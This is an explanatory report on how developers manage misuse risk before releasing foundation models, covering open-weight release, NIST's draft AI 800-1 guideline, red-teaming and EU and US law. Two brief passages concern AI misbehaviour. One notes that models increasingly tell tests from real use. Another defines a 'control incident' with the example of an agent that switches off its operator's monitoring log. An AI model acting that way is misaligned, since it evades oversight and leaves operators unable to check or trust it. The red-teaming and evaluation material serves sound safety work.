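# Managing misuse risk before foundation models are released, and the problem of open-weight release

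## Foundation models, ways of releasing them, and the stage before release

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. This generality also lets people use a model for harm, such as writing malicious code or planning an attack with a biological agent. Misuse risk is the likelihood and severity of harm that people deliberately use a model to cause. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies increasingly expect a developer to address misuse risk before it releases a model. How well the developer can do so depends on how it releases the model, especially whether it keeps the model on its own servers or publishes it as a file that anyone can download.

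### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A foundation model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, describes how training sets those strengths. The developer feeds the network examples, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce the error. The strengths are numbers called the model's weights, and after billions or trillions of examples they hold what the network has learned.

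A model's weights are numbers stored in a file. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at one byte each, with some loss of precision. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without help from the company that trained it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the one-byte version needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 at the time. Users can also rent processors from a cloud provider. Nearly all of the expense is in training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, and copying the weights afterwards is cheap.

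Training has two main phases. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by rewarding useful answers and penalising bad ones. Developers usually also train the model to refuse dangerous requests during this phase.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data. The original developer can do this, and so can anyone else who has the weights. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than pre-training, and shortcuts such as low-rank adaptation reduce these requirements further. Low-rank adaptation keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer's weights form a table *W* with 10,000 rows and 10,000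 columns, or 100 million numbers. The user trains two thin tables, *B* (10,000 by 8) and *A* (8 by 10,000), and runs the model with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The two tables contain 160,000 numbers in total, less than 0.2% of the number in *W*. A developer assessing misuse risk therefore has to consider the models that other people could make from its weights, as well as the model it trained.

### The range of release options

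Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through an application programming interface (API, which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let outsiders study and audit more of the system but leave the developer with less control over risk. Solaiman treated gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision. A developer can gate a website, an API or a download, but a fully open system is public by definition. The table below combines this scale with a similar one from Bengio and colleagues.

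| Form of release | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing directly | DeepMind's Gopher, when announced |
| Vetted partners | Selected people study or test the model | OpenAI's research partners for GPT-2 |
| Hosted service: website or app | Type requests and read the answers | Midjourney |
| Hosted service: API | Build the model into other software, and sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's servers | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
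| Gated download | Approved applicants receive the weights | Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 |
| Published weights | Anyone can download, run and modify the model | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 |
| Weights, training data and code | Anyone can also study how the model came about and try to reproduce it | Pythia, OLMo |

In a hosted release, people use the model while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. This covers the website, app and API rows. Open-weight release covers the last two rows, because it requires only that the weights be published, with or without data and code. The gated download is an intermediate case that doesn't fit neatly into either category.

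A model's place on this scale does not determine how many people can use it, for good or ill. Solaiman and colleagues separate release from access. A university group may lack the hardware to run a very large open-weight model, while people with little technical skill, including malicious ones, can use a hosted model through a simple chat window.

Most downloadable models are not open source, although many people use that label for all of them. Bengio and colleagues define an open-source model as one released with its essential components, including source code, training data and documentation, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. People still disagree about which components must be included. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body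 for open-source software, and found that none included the information about training data that the definition requires.

Licences also vary. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models have permissive licences, whereas Meta's Llama and Muse licences forbid certain uses, and that courts have yet to test many of these terms. The dispute over the label matters less for misuse risk than for science, because the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune a model. A clause against harmful use is a contract term and does not stop the software from running.

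### What a developer can do under hosted release

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists three controls available to a developer that hosts its model: gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

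A developer can control who gets access by requiring an account, checking customers' identities, or reserving the riskiest functions for organisations it trusts. It can also shut accounts down. Solaiman points out that these controls are imperfect because users share passwords and screens.

The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use because every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can keep logs, filter inputs and outputs, limit how many requests each user may send, and look for patterns of abuse. But a request for help with network software looks much the same whether it comes from a security engineer or an intruder, and Tse and colleagues concede that hosted providers have a limited view of what customers do with the output.

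Changing or withdrawing a hosted model is the control with the widest reach, because it affects every user at once. A developer that discovers a flaw can retrain the model, tighten a filter or switch the model off. This control also works together with monitoring and account closure. A developer that detects abuse through monitoring can close the account, then update the model to make the same trick harder for others. None of these three controls reaches people who run their own copy of published weights, because the developer cannot see or control their machines.

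### The stage before release

Between training a model and releasing it, the developer holds the only copies. During this period it can test for dangerous abilities, retrain the model, add safeguards, narrow the planned release or cancel it. Most guidance and law on misuse risk sets duties for this period, on the assumption that a developer can find the risk then and do something about it. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

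The period before release matters more when the developer plans to publish the model's weights. The developer of a hosted model can still correct mistakes after release, but once weights are public, corrections will no longer reach every copy. Tse and colleagues describe the choice as one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot close a model whose weights are already public. Waiting keeps both options open but delays any benefits of publication.

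A developer may be limited in how much it can learn in this period. Solaiman observed that some effects of a system may not be detectable before deployment, so audits have to continue afterwards. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. The assumption that the developer holds the only copies can also be wrong. Two episodes, four years apart, show the period first working roughly as intended and then failing.

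In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose fluent text raised fears of mass-produced disinformation and spam. It released the model in four sizes over nine months, from the smallest to the full version of 1.5 billion weights. Between releases it studied possible harms, internally and with outside partners. Each release was irreversible, but OpenAI withheld the largest model while others tried the smaller ones. This in effect lengthened the stage before release and let OpenAI gather evidence during it. The approach was controversial among researchers at the time. In 2023 Solaiman still listed it as a recommended tactic, and found that restricted access to language models had become more common since GPT-2, especially for larger models from big companies.

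In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights as a gated download, only to researchers who applied. Within about a week somebody had posted the files on a public forum, and anyone could download them. The result was very close to an open-weight release, which Meta had not prepared for.

Solaiman had pointed out shortly before that researchers share material within their own circles, and that a developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved user passes the weights on. In 2022, Stability AI had planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman nonetheless defended gated downloads as a barrier worth having. That may be right for casual misuse, but one recipient can remove the barrier for everybody, so it is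 a weak basis for a decision about severe harm. A developer considering a gated download would do well to assess the risk as if the weights would become public.

### The benefits claimed for open weights

Developers who publish weights give up those means of control for benefits that they and many others consider large. Several of the fullest accounts of these benefits come from interested parties: Z.AI, which publishes weights; Mozilla, which campaigns for openness; and Nathan Lambert, who builds open models.

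The first benefit of open weights that Tse and colleagues list is outside scrutiny. With the weights in hand, independent researchers can look for bugs and biases and compare a developer's claims with what the model does. They can also attack the model with the same tools an adversary would use, which is more realistic than sending requests to a hosted service. Bengio and colleagues agree that a wider pool of evaluators is more likely to find a harmful flaw, but stress that this is not guaranteed. A developer can get some of this benefit without publishing the weights by giving auditors full access before release, but the model is then examined only by people the developer selected.

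The research case for releasing weights is partly technical, because some work on how models function internally requires direct access to the weights, which an ordinary API does not give. Lambert lists models whose published weights researchers have used, from Meta's OPT in 2022 to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in 2026, and argues that openness underlies both education and scientific progress. To repeat the training, however, a laboratory also needs the data and code, which most publishers withhold.

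Mozilla cites prices in its argument about competition. In September 2026 the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on a widely used index of capability. The list price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. Closed developers were also competing with one another during that time, so open weights cannot account for the whole fall. Prices can also rise, as they did in August, when DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6.

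Local control of data is the benefit that depends most directly on having the weights. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send sensitive records to another company. Solaiman and colleagues add that the organisation can keep using the same version of the model for as long as it likes and adapt it without restriction. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. However, in Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling.

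One argument for open-weight release is that security teams need capable models too. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own infrastructure to find vulnerabilities and respond to incidents, while depending less on a handful of closed providers. But attackers can download the same files, and Bengio and colleagues regard the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI as uncertain. The benefit to defenders is therefore less certain than the benefit to the privacy of a hospital's records.

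### Who publishes open weights in late 2026

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. The main publishers are now Alibaba (the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.AI (GLM) and MiniMax. Chinese laboratories at first often built on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December and about three months behind the best hosted models, by Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Qwen alone, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

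In the United States, Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka ranks it first among American open-weight models. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October, previously held that place. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and Google the Gemma models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Smaller American publishers include Thinking Machines Lab, Arcee AI and the non-profit Ai2, which also releases its training data and code.

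Several of these companies publish some models and keep others closed. Meta holds back Muse Wonder, which is more advanced than Muse Spark Open, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Baidu used to have a closed strategy but now publishes the weights of some of its flagship models.

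## What risk management before release involves

While a model's only copies are in its developer's hands, the developer can work out who might misuse it, test how much it would help them, and decide how to release it. The fullest official account of this process is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines. The institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued a first draft in July 2024 and an expanded second draft in January 2025.

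### Misuse, accidents and control incidents

The institute counts a harm as misuse only if somebody deliberately uses a model to cause it. A fraudster who has a model write deceptive emails is misusing it, and so is a hacker who has it search a hospital's network for weaknesses.

Accidents lack that intent. If a clinic's model misreads a dose, the harm may be just as serious, but nobody sought it, and it falls outside AI 800-1. A model can also act against the people operating it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written jointly with two US security agencies, contains a definition of such a "control incident". An AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures, and neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. For example, an agent whose task is to speed up a program might switch off the log that its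 operator uses to check on it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) likewise lists misuse, malfunction and unintended actions separately. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now writes where it used to write AI.)

Assessing misuse risk and assessing the risk of a control incident require different evidence. For misuse, a developer has to study what people outside the company want, what they can already do and what stands in their way. It also has to study what the model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, in order to assess the risk of a control incident. The same ability can increase both risks, since a model that is good at breaking into computers is useful to a criminal and harder for its operator to contain.

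### The seven objectives

AI 800-1 applies to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counts even if it has safeguards. The harms in scope range from biological weapons and cyberattacks to sexual abuse imagery, which people already make with AI.

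The U.S. AI Safety Institute set seven objectives, mainly for the original developer, and suggested practices and records for each. A developer may choose other practices if it keeps similar records and explains why those practices work at least as well.

| Objective | When | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify misuse risk | Before training, with later updates | Comparable models it consulted; threat profiles and how it chose them; a risk assessment for each profile |
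| 2. Plan | From the start, with revisions throughout | Safeguards for each capability; why they should be enough; what to do if they are not |
| 3. Protect the model from theft | For as long as the model must stay confidential | Evidence on the risk of theft; security measures |
| 4. Measure risk | During training, after it, and once the model is inside a product | Tasks, results, and methods in enough detail to repeat; each red team's goal, skills, time and access |
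| 5. Mitigate risk | Before each deployment | Safeguards and evidence that they work; the level of access; the grounds for judging the risk acceptable |
| 6. Monitor and respond | After deployment | Monitoring methods for each distribution channel; roles in an incident; policies for outside researchers |
| 7. Disclose | Regularly, for example with each major version | A public transparency report; who receives further details; how it reports incidents |

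### Forecasting capabilities from comparable models

The process starts before training, when there is no model to test, so the developer forecasts from "proxy models", deployed models that probably have similar capabilities to the planned one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends favouring proxies that many people have used and studied. The developer gathers evidence on how often people misuse the proxy, how useful it is for harmful work and how effective its safeguards are.

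The developer then adjusts the forecast for differences between the proxy and the new model, including the resources available to develop the new one. The forecast is less certain when those differences are larger or the evidence about the proxy is poor. Models that are much weaker or stronger than the new one can still be informative. If a weaker model already presents some misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new model. If the forecast cannot rule out a dangerous capability, the developer should test more often during training and prepare stronger safeguards. It can also let outside experts experiment with partly trained versions.

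After release, the developer can compare its forecast with what happened to learn how far to trust the next forecast. This way of forecasting suits a model that resembles its predecessors. It is weakest for a model far more capable than any already deployed, because such a model has no close proxy, and its risks are also the hardest to estimate by other means. The institute concedes that training data, computing power and model size predict capabilities only roughly.

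### Threat profiles

With a forecast in hand, the developer writes threat profiles. Each has four parts:

- the people who might misuse the model
- the chain of tasks they must complete to cause harm
- how the model would help with each task
- the harm that would follow

One capability may need several threat profiles, because a criminal group and a national government would use automated searches for software flaws in different ways. A profile should cover every step leading to harm, because a model often helps with only some of them. For example, someone planning a chemical attack needs materials, equipment and a way to spread the agent, as well as any help from a model.

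For each profile, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of harm, in numbers or in words. It considers how many people have the motive and the means, which physical obstacles remain, and how well society could defend itself. It counts only marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what existing tools allow.

Developers' published descriptions of attackers often give little detail. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the safety policies that twelve AI companies had published by April 2026. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Other policies used terms such as "well-resourced" without defining them. Major publishers of open weights such as DeepSeek and MiniMax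 had largely disclosed no such information, although they have the least control over their models after release.

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would specify these before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. This would make results easier to compare and stop a company from choosing a weak attacker after seeing the scores.

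### Planning safeguards and protecting the weights

Under the second objective, the developer decides which safeguards each anticipated capability would require, weighs their benefits and drawbacks, and reserves the staff and time to build and test them. It also writes down what it will do if tests show the safeguards are inadequate, because that is easier to settle early than in the weeks before a launch.

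The third objective concerns theft of the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model can run it without the developer's filters or account checks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute treats this separately from misuse by a customer with legitimate access, such as someone who gets around the model's refusals. The developer considers who might want to steal the weights, including its own employees, and how skilled they are. It may also hire a team to attempt a break-in. Protective measures include limiting who can handle the weights, requiring two people to act together, and blocking large outgoing data transfers. If the risk of theft rises, the developer should change or halt further development until it has the risk under control.

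A company that intends to publish its weights has less need to protect them, but a theft before release would still prevent it from choosing whether and when to publish. Stability AI lost control of the timing when the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked before their planned release.

### From cheap tests to costly ones

Under the fourth objective, the developer measures what the model can do. The simplest tests are fixed questions with known answers, which a computer can score in bulk. In more realistic tests, the model uses software tools or tries to break into a practice computer network. Experts can also pose as attackers in conversation with the model and grade its answers. The most expensive tests are laboratory experiments and uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with the model's help. Zhang describes a 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, in which novices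 with access to leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search.

How much a test result proves depends on how closely the test resembles the misuse. An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system closely resembles a real attack. Helping someone make a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one is a safe substitute. Other tests cover a single step of the harmful task, draw on similar skills, or are easier than the misuse.

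If a model fails a task that is clearly easier than the misuse, it will probably fail at the misuse too. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore suggests starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more precise, resource-intensive ones when the results are inconclusive or suggest danger. Passing an easy test does not show that the model is dangerous, because the ability may disappear under realistic conditions.

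A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. They should vary the prompts, add supporting software and fine-tune the model where that would help, and allow for attackers who could put in more effort than they did. Testing modified versions matters most for models released with open weights. Testers should also check that the test questions did not appear in the training data, since the model may have memorised the answers.

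This sequence works less well as models improve, because fewer of them fail the easy tests. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

### Matching the red team to the attacker

To test whether an attacker could get past the safeguards, which capability tests do not establish, the developer uses a red team, a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses. The team's result is weak evidence unless the team resembles the attacker in the threat profile, so the institute recommends comparing their expertise, resources and time. If real attackers would have more of these, the developer can compensate by giving the team deeper access or extra resources, or by splitting a hard task into parts.

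The team that tests the system should know at least as much about it as an attacker would. It should have a clear goal, a reason to succeed, independence from the developer, and protection from legal action or account bans. If the real goal is too dangerous to attempt, the substitute must be at least as easy to achieve. Otherwise, the team could fail at the substitute even though an attacker could achieve the real goal.

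The developer can test the bare model, the model with safeguards, and the finished product. It then looks for the lowest level of access at which the testing team succeeds, from a restricted API up to possession of the weights. The number of attempts also matters. Zhang asks whether success within five tries or within a hundred better reflects an attacker's time and money, which can't be answered without describing the attacker.

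### Residual risk, the margin of safety and the release decision

Under the fifth objective, the developer uses these measurements to make a decision about release. The developer puts safeguards in place and estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains when the safeguards are working. The estimate applies only to one planned form of release because it depends on how many people have access and how deep that access is.

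The estimate will often be too low. Real attackers may have more time than the red team, share ways around the safeguards, or combine the model with tools that appear later. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests leaving a margin of safety, which it defines as a buffer between the risk measured before deployment and the actual risk the deployment presents. The margin should be larger for harms that are more severe or less certain. The institute gives no formula, but a developer with a numerical limit could apply the idea as

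*R* + *M* ≤ *L*

where *R* is the measured residual risk, *M* the margin of safety and *L* the highest risk the developer will accept. The margin is then the gap that must remain between the measurement and the limit.

If the sum exceeds the limit, the developer can add safeguards and test again, delay the release to get a better estimate, or release the model to fewer people. The institute favours releases that produce real-world evidence without much risk, such as offering a hosted service before publishing weights. If no practical safeguard is enough, the institute says delaying development itself may be appropriate.

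### Monitoring and disclosure

The sixth and seventh objectives mostly concern what happens after release, but they also affect the decision whether to release. A developer that cannot detect misuse or respond to it needs stronger assurance before it releases a model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends automated detection with human review of suspicious cases, named people responsible for incidents, and drills for urgent incidents. Developers should also promise not to sue or ban researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and pay rewards for the flaws they find.

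Developers cannot see most use of a model whose weights are published, so the institute suggests that they collect reports of misuse and work with the websites that host model files. Those websites could act against modified versions distributed for harmful purposes.

Transparency reports should cover test methods and results, safeguards, relevant facts about the training data, and how the developer made its decisions. The developer may withhold details that would help an attacker, and may share some records only with national security agencies. It should also send incident reports to other developers and public databases.

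### An example with phishing

In this invented example, a company plans a hosted model and worries that criminals will use it for phishing, which means sending deceptive emails to steal passwords. The company's threat profile describes a gang of five with little technical skill. The gang has to find targets, write convincing messages, run a fake login page, answer replies and move the stolen money. The model would help with the messages and replies, and the harm would be financial loss.

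With existing tools, such a gang sends 10,000 tailored messages a month. One recipient in 100 gives up a password, and one stolen password in 20 leads to a theft averaging $2,000. The result is five thefts a month, totaling $10,000. The company uses its previous model as the proxy, and abuse reports suggest that model let gangs double their output. The company forecasts that the new model will multiply output by three to five.

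The developer plans to use a content filter, limit bulk writing and close accounts. It sets its limit at $500,000 a month in added losses across all gangs, and decides to serve only verified businesses if the safeguards fall short. Copying the weights requires two employees, because someone who stole them could run the model without the filter.

Testing begins with 500 harmless persuasive emails to fictional people. Graders prefer the new model's version to the old one's in 70% of cases, which does not rule out a problem. The company then arranges a more expensive trial with firms that already run phishing drills for their staff. Testers playing the gang collect 200 passwords from 20,000 messages written with existing tools, and 300 from 20,000 written with the new model. They also work four times as fast with the model. A gang using it could therefore send 40,000 messages a month, get 600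 passwords and steal $60,000 in 30 thefts, which is $50,000 a month more than without the model. Across an estimated 50 gangs, the model adds $2.5 million a month.

A red team of four former fraud investigators then spends two weeks attacking the safeguards. Since real gangs have months, the company explains to the team how the filter works. The safeguards prevent 90% of the added harm, which leaves a residual risk of $250,000, half the company's limit. But the company expects gangs to learn, so it allows for the safeguards preventing only 70%. Added losses would then be $750,000, which is $500,000 more than the residual risk, so the company sets its margin of safety at $500,000. With that margin included, the risk is over the limit and the planned release fails the rule.

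The company limits access to verified businesses instead, and estimates that ten gangs will still get in. At 70% prevention the added loss is 10 × $50,000 × 0.3, or $150,000, so the company goes ahead with the limited release. Over three months of monitoring, it learns how gangs evade the filter and retrains it. A second red team works for six weeks, and the cautious estimate of prevention rises to 85%. Opening the service to everyone would now add $375,000 a month in losses, which is within the limit. The company does so and publishes its results, but leaves out the details of what triggers the filter.

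If the company had wanted to publish the weights, it could not have counted on the filter, the limits or the account closures, and the estimate would have gone back up to about $2.5 million, five times the limit. The decision to host the model also depends on a guess about how many gangs would use it. If 100 did, the final figure would be $750,000 and the company should not have opened the service.

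### Difficulties that the institute acknowledges

No test in the example measured the number of gangs, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists several similar problems. Harm depends on many things other than the model, including physical equipment and existing controls on dangerous materials. A general-purpose model can also be used in products and fields that its developer never considered.

Attackers are hard to imitate. A company may lack their time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge, and a fully realistic exercise might be dangerous or unethical. Information about chemical and biological weapons is often secret, so the company may not know which abilities to look for. Results on one task may also not carry over to another that looks closely related.

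Safeguards are often brittle. A model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the user rephrases it or adds some text, and there are few methods for judging how well safeguards will work in real use. Unrealistic tests can exaggerate a danger, and an under-resourced red team can miss one. A margin of safety helps only with missed dangers, and its size is a matter of judgement.

### Comments on the first draft

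Much of the criticism in 2024 concerned how far developers could rely on risk estimates. Schuett, Williams and three colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on the guideline of the same name, argued that these estimates were too unreliable to decide a release by checking them against a fixed limit. All five work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in Oxford, but wrote in their own names. They preferred capability thresholds, under which a developer may release a model that reaches a specified level of dangerous ability only with adequate safeguards. Developers can test for an ability more reliably than they can estimate total harm, though estimates of harm would still help them decide where to put the thresholds.

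The GovAI researchers also wanted a safety case for the most capable models, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They had counted about 180 public models that met the criteria for size and training method, and they asked NIST to clarify which models were in scope. They wanted developers of open models to assess risk more extensively before release.

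Industry groups were more worried about the burden. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) said that methods for measuring misuse risk were at an early stage and that NIST should call some practices aspirational. It considered the fifth objective extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for an open one. It also warned that lawmakers might turn voluntary practices into requirements, as Colorado had done with earlier NIST guidance.

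The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and researchers that promotes open AI, objected to advice that assumed a developer could withdraw or monitor a model. It asked NIST to assess marginal risk, consider benefits, and assign duties to the companies that adapt and deploy models. For open models, it proposed red-teaming and safety fine-tuning before release, along with guides and safety tools for later users. These measures are useful, but the developer still cannot withdraw an open model after a mistake.

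Two think tanks asked for structural changes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended organizing the objectives by stage of a model's life, from before training to incident analysis. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked AISI to distinguish predictable risks from those that depend on context, and to address systems in which several models interact.

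### What the second draft changed

The institute received comments from more than 70 experts. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute responded by emphasizing marginal risk more, adapting the advice for open models, and covering other companies in the supply chain. It also added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. The AI Alliance said NIST had adopted many of the alliance's recommendations.

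Some wording changes made the guideline less demanding. The third objective, previously about managing the risk of model theft, now includes the words "if necessary", which accommodates developers who plan to publish their models. According to a footnote, the state of the science may prevent developers from fully achieving some objectives. If a developer cannot manage the risk adequately, it should now "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed".

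The GovAI researchers got less of what they wanted, since the seven objectives include neither capability thresholds nor safety cases. Developers do, however, have to match safeguards to anticipated capabilities and explain why those safeguards are adequate. IAPS got a diagram showing where the objectives fall in a model's life cycle, but the structure of the objectives did not change.

### Comments on the second draft

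The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, called the new version "a marked improvement". It wanted developers to consult independent experts when writing threat profiles, designing tests and assembling red teams, because employees have a stake in the result. Those experts should include social scientists, who know more about how offenders behave. CDT also asked the institute to explain the purpose of each record, because vague documents often help nobody. It asked the institute to protect privacy during monitoring too, noting that a developer can look for misuse in anonymised, aggregated data without reading users' conversations indiscriminately.

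The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the advice for other companies and the added detail on timing, but asked for risk thresholds. This request conflicts with the GovAI researchers' warning about the first draft. The second draft leaves thresholds to each developer's risk tolerance, so two companies could follow the same steps, measure the same risk and reach opposite decisions.

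### Still a draft

NIST has not finalised AI 800-1. The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's regulatory database entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still listed the guideline as "processing consultation" in December 2025. A year later, NIST's list of updates includes the second draft and several newer documents, but no final version or full replacement.

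In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its newer documents cover parts of the process, mainly measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests, with comments open until March 2026. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of test results. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* announced a draft on measuring uplift, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

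## What laws require before a model is made available

NIST's guideline is voluntary, but the European Union, California and New York have made parts of the same process mandatory for developers of the most capable models. The EU AI Act has applied to these models since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU, California and New York laws impose duties when a model becomes available to others, so it matters how each law defines that moment. None of the three forbids open-weight release or requires developers to ask permission for it.

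### The parts of a pre-release obligation

A pre-release obligation has five parts:

- the models and developers it covers
- the event that triggers it
- what the developer must have done by then
- who judges whether that is enough
- what follows a breach

A gap in one part of a law can make the other parts ineffective. For example, a strict testing rule doesn't apply to a company that shares its model in a way that doesn't trigger the rule.

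Laws also differ in what they require developers to do before release. A duty to assess requires the developer to find out how the model could be misused. A duty to disclose requires it to tell the public or a regulator what it found. A duty to reduce risk requires safeguards, and a duty not to release bars release while some condition holds, usually that the risk is too high. A developer could test a model thoroughly, discover that it helps novices make nerve agents, publish that finding and release the model the same day, and still meet its duties to assess and disclose. A duty to reduce risk would require it to add safeguards, but if those failed, only a duty not to release would prevent the release.

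### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" and the organisation responsible for it the "provider". As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

The duties that matter most for misuse fall only on providers of models with "systemic risk", which is risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model is less capable than the Act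 presumes.

The experts who drafted the Act's code of practice assumed that these duties would apply to five to fifteen providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to revise the threshold.

### "Placing on the market"

In the EU, "placing on the market" triggers the legal requirements. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as making a model available on the Union market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge.

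The Commission's FAQ lists APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into an application as ways of placing a model on the market. An open-weight release therefore triggers the same duties as a hosted one. The provider's location makes no difference. De Gregorio (2025), a security researcher, points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that posting a model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files, is enough to bring it under the Act. A university or hobbyist might argue that its release isn't a "commercial activity" and so isn't covered, but a company such as Alibaba or Meta hardly could.

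A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. The Commission's summary of these duties contains no rule for a model whose risk stays too high after mitigation.

### The Code of Practice and the decision to proceed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies that rule for providers that sign it. The Code is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act, and a provider that does not sign must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Mistral, the leading French publisher of open weights, committed to the Code. Meta declined to sign (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't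 sign code of practice*).

The Code's chapter on severe risks, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out the steps a provider follows. The provider writes a framework describing how it will manage risk, and finalizes it at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It defines risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk.

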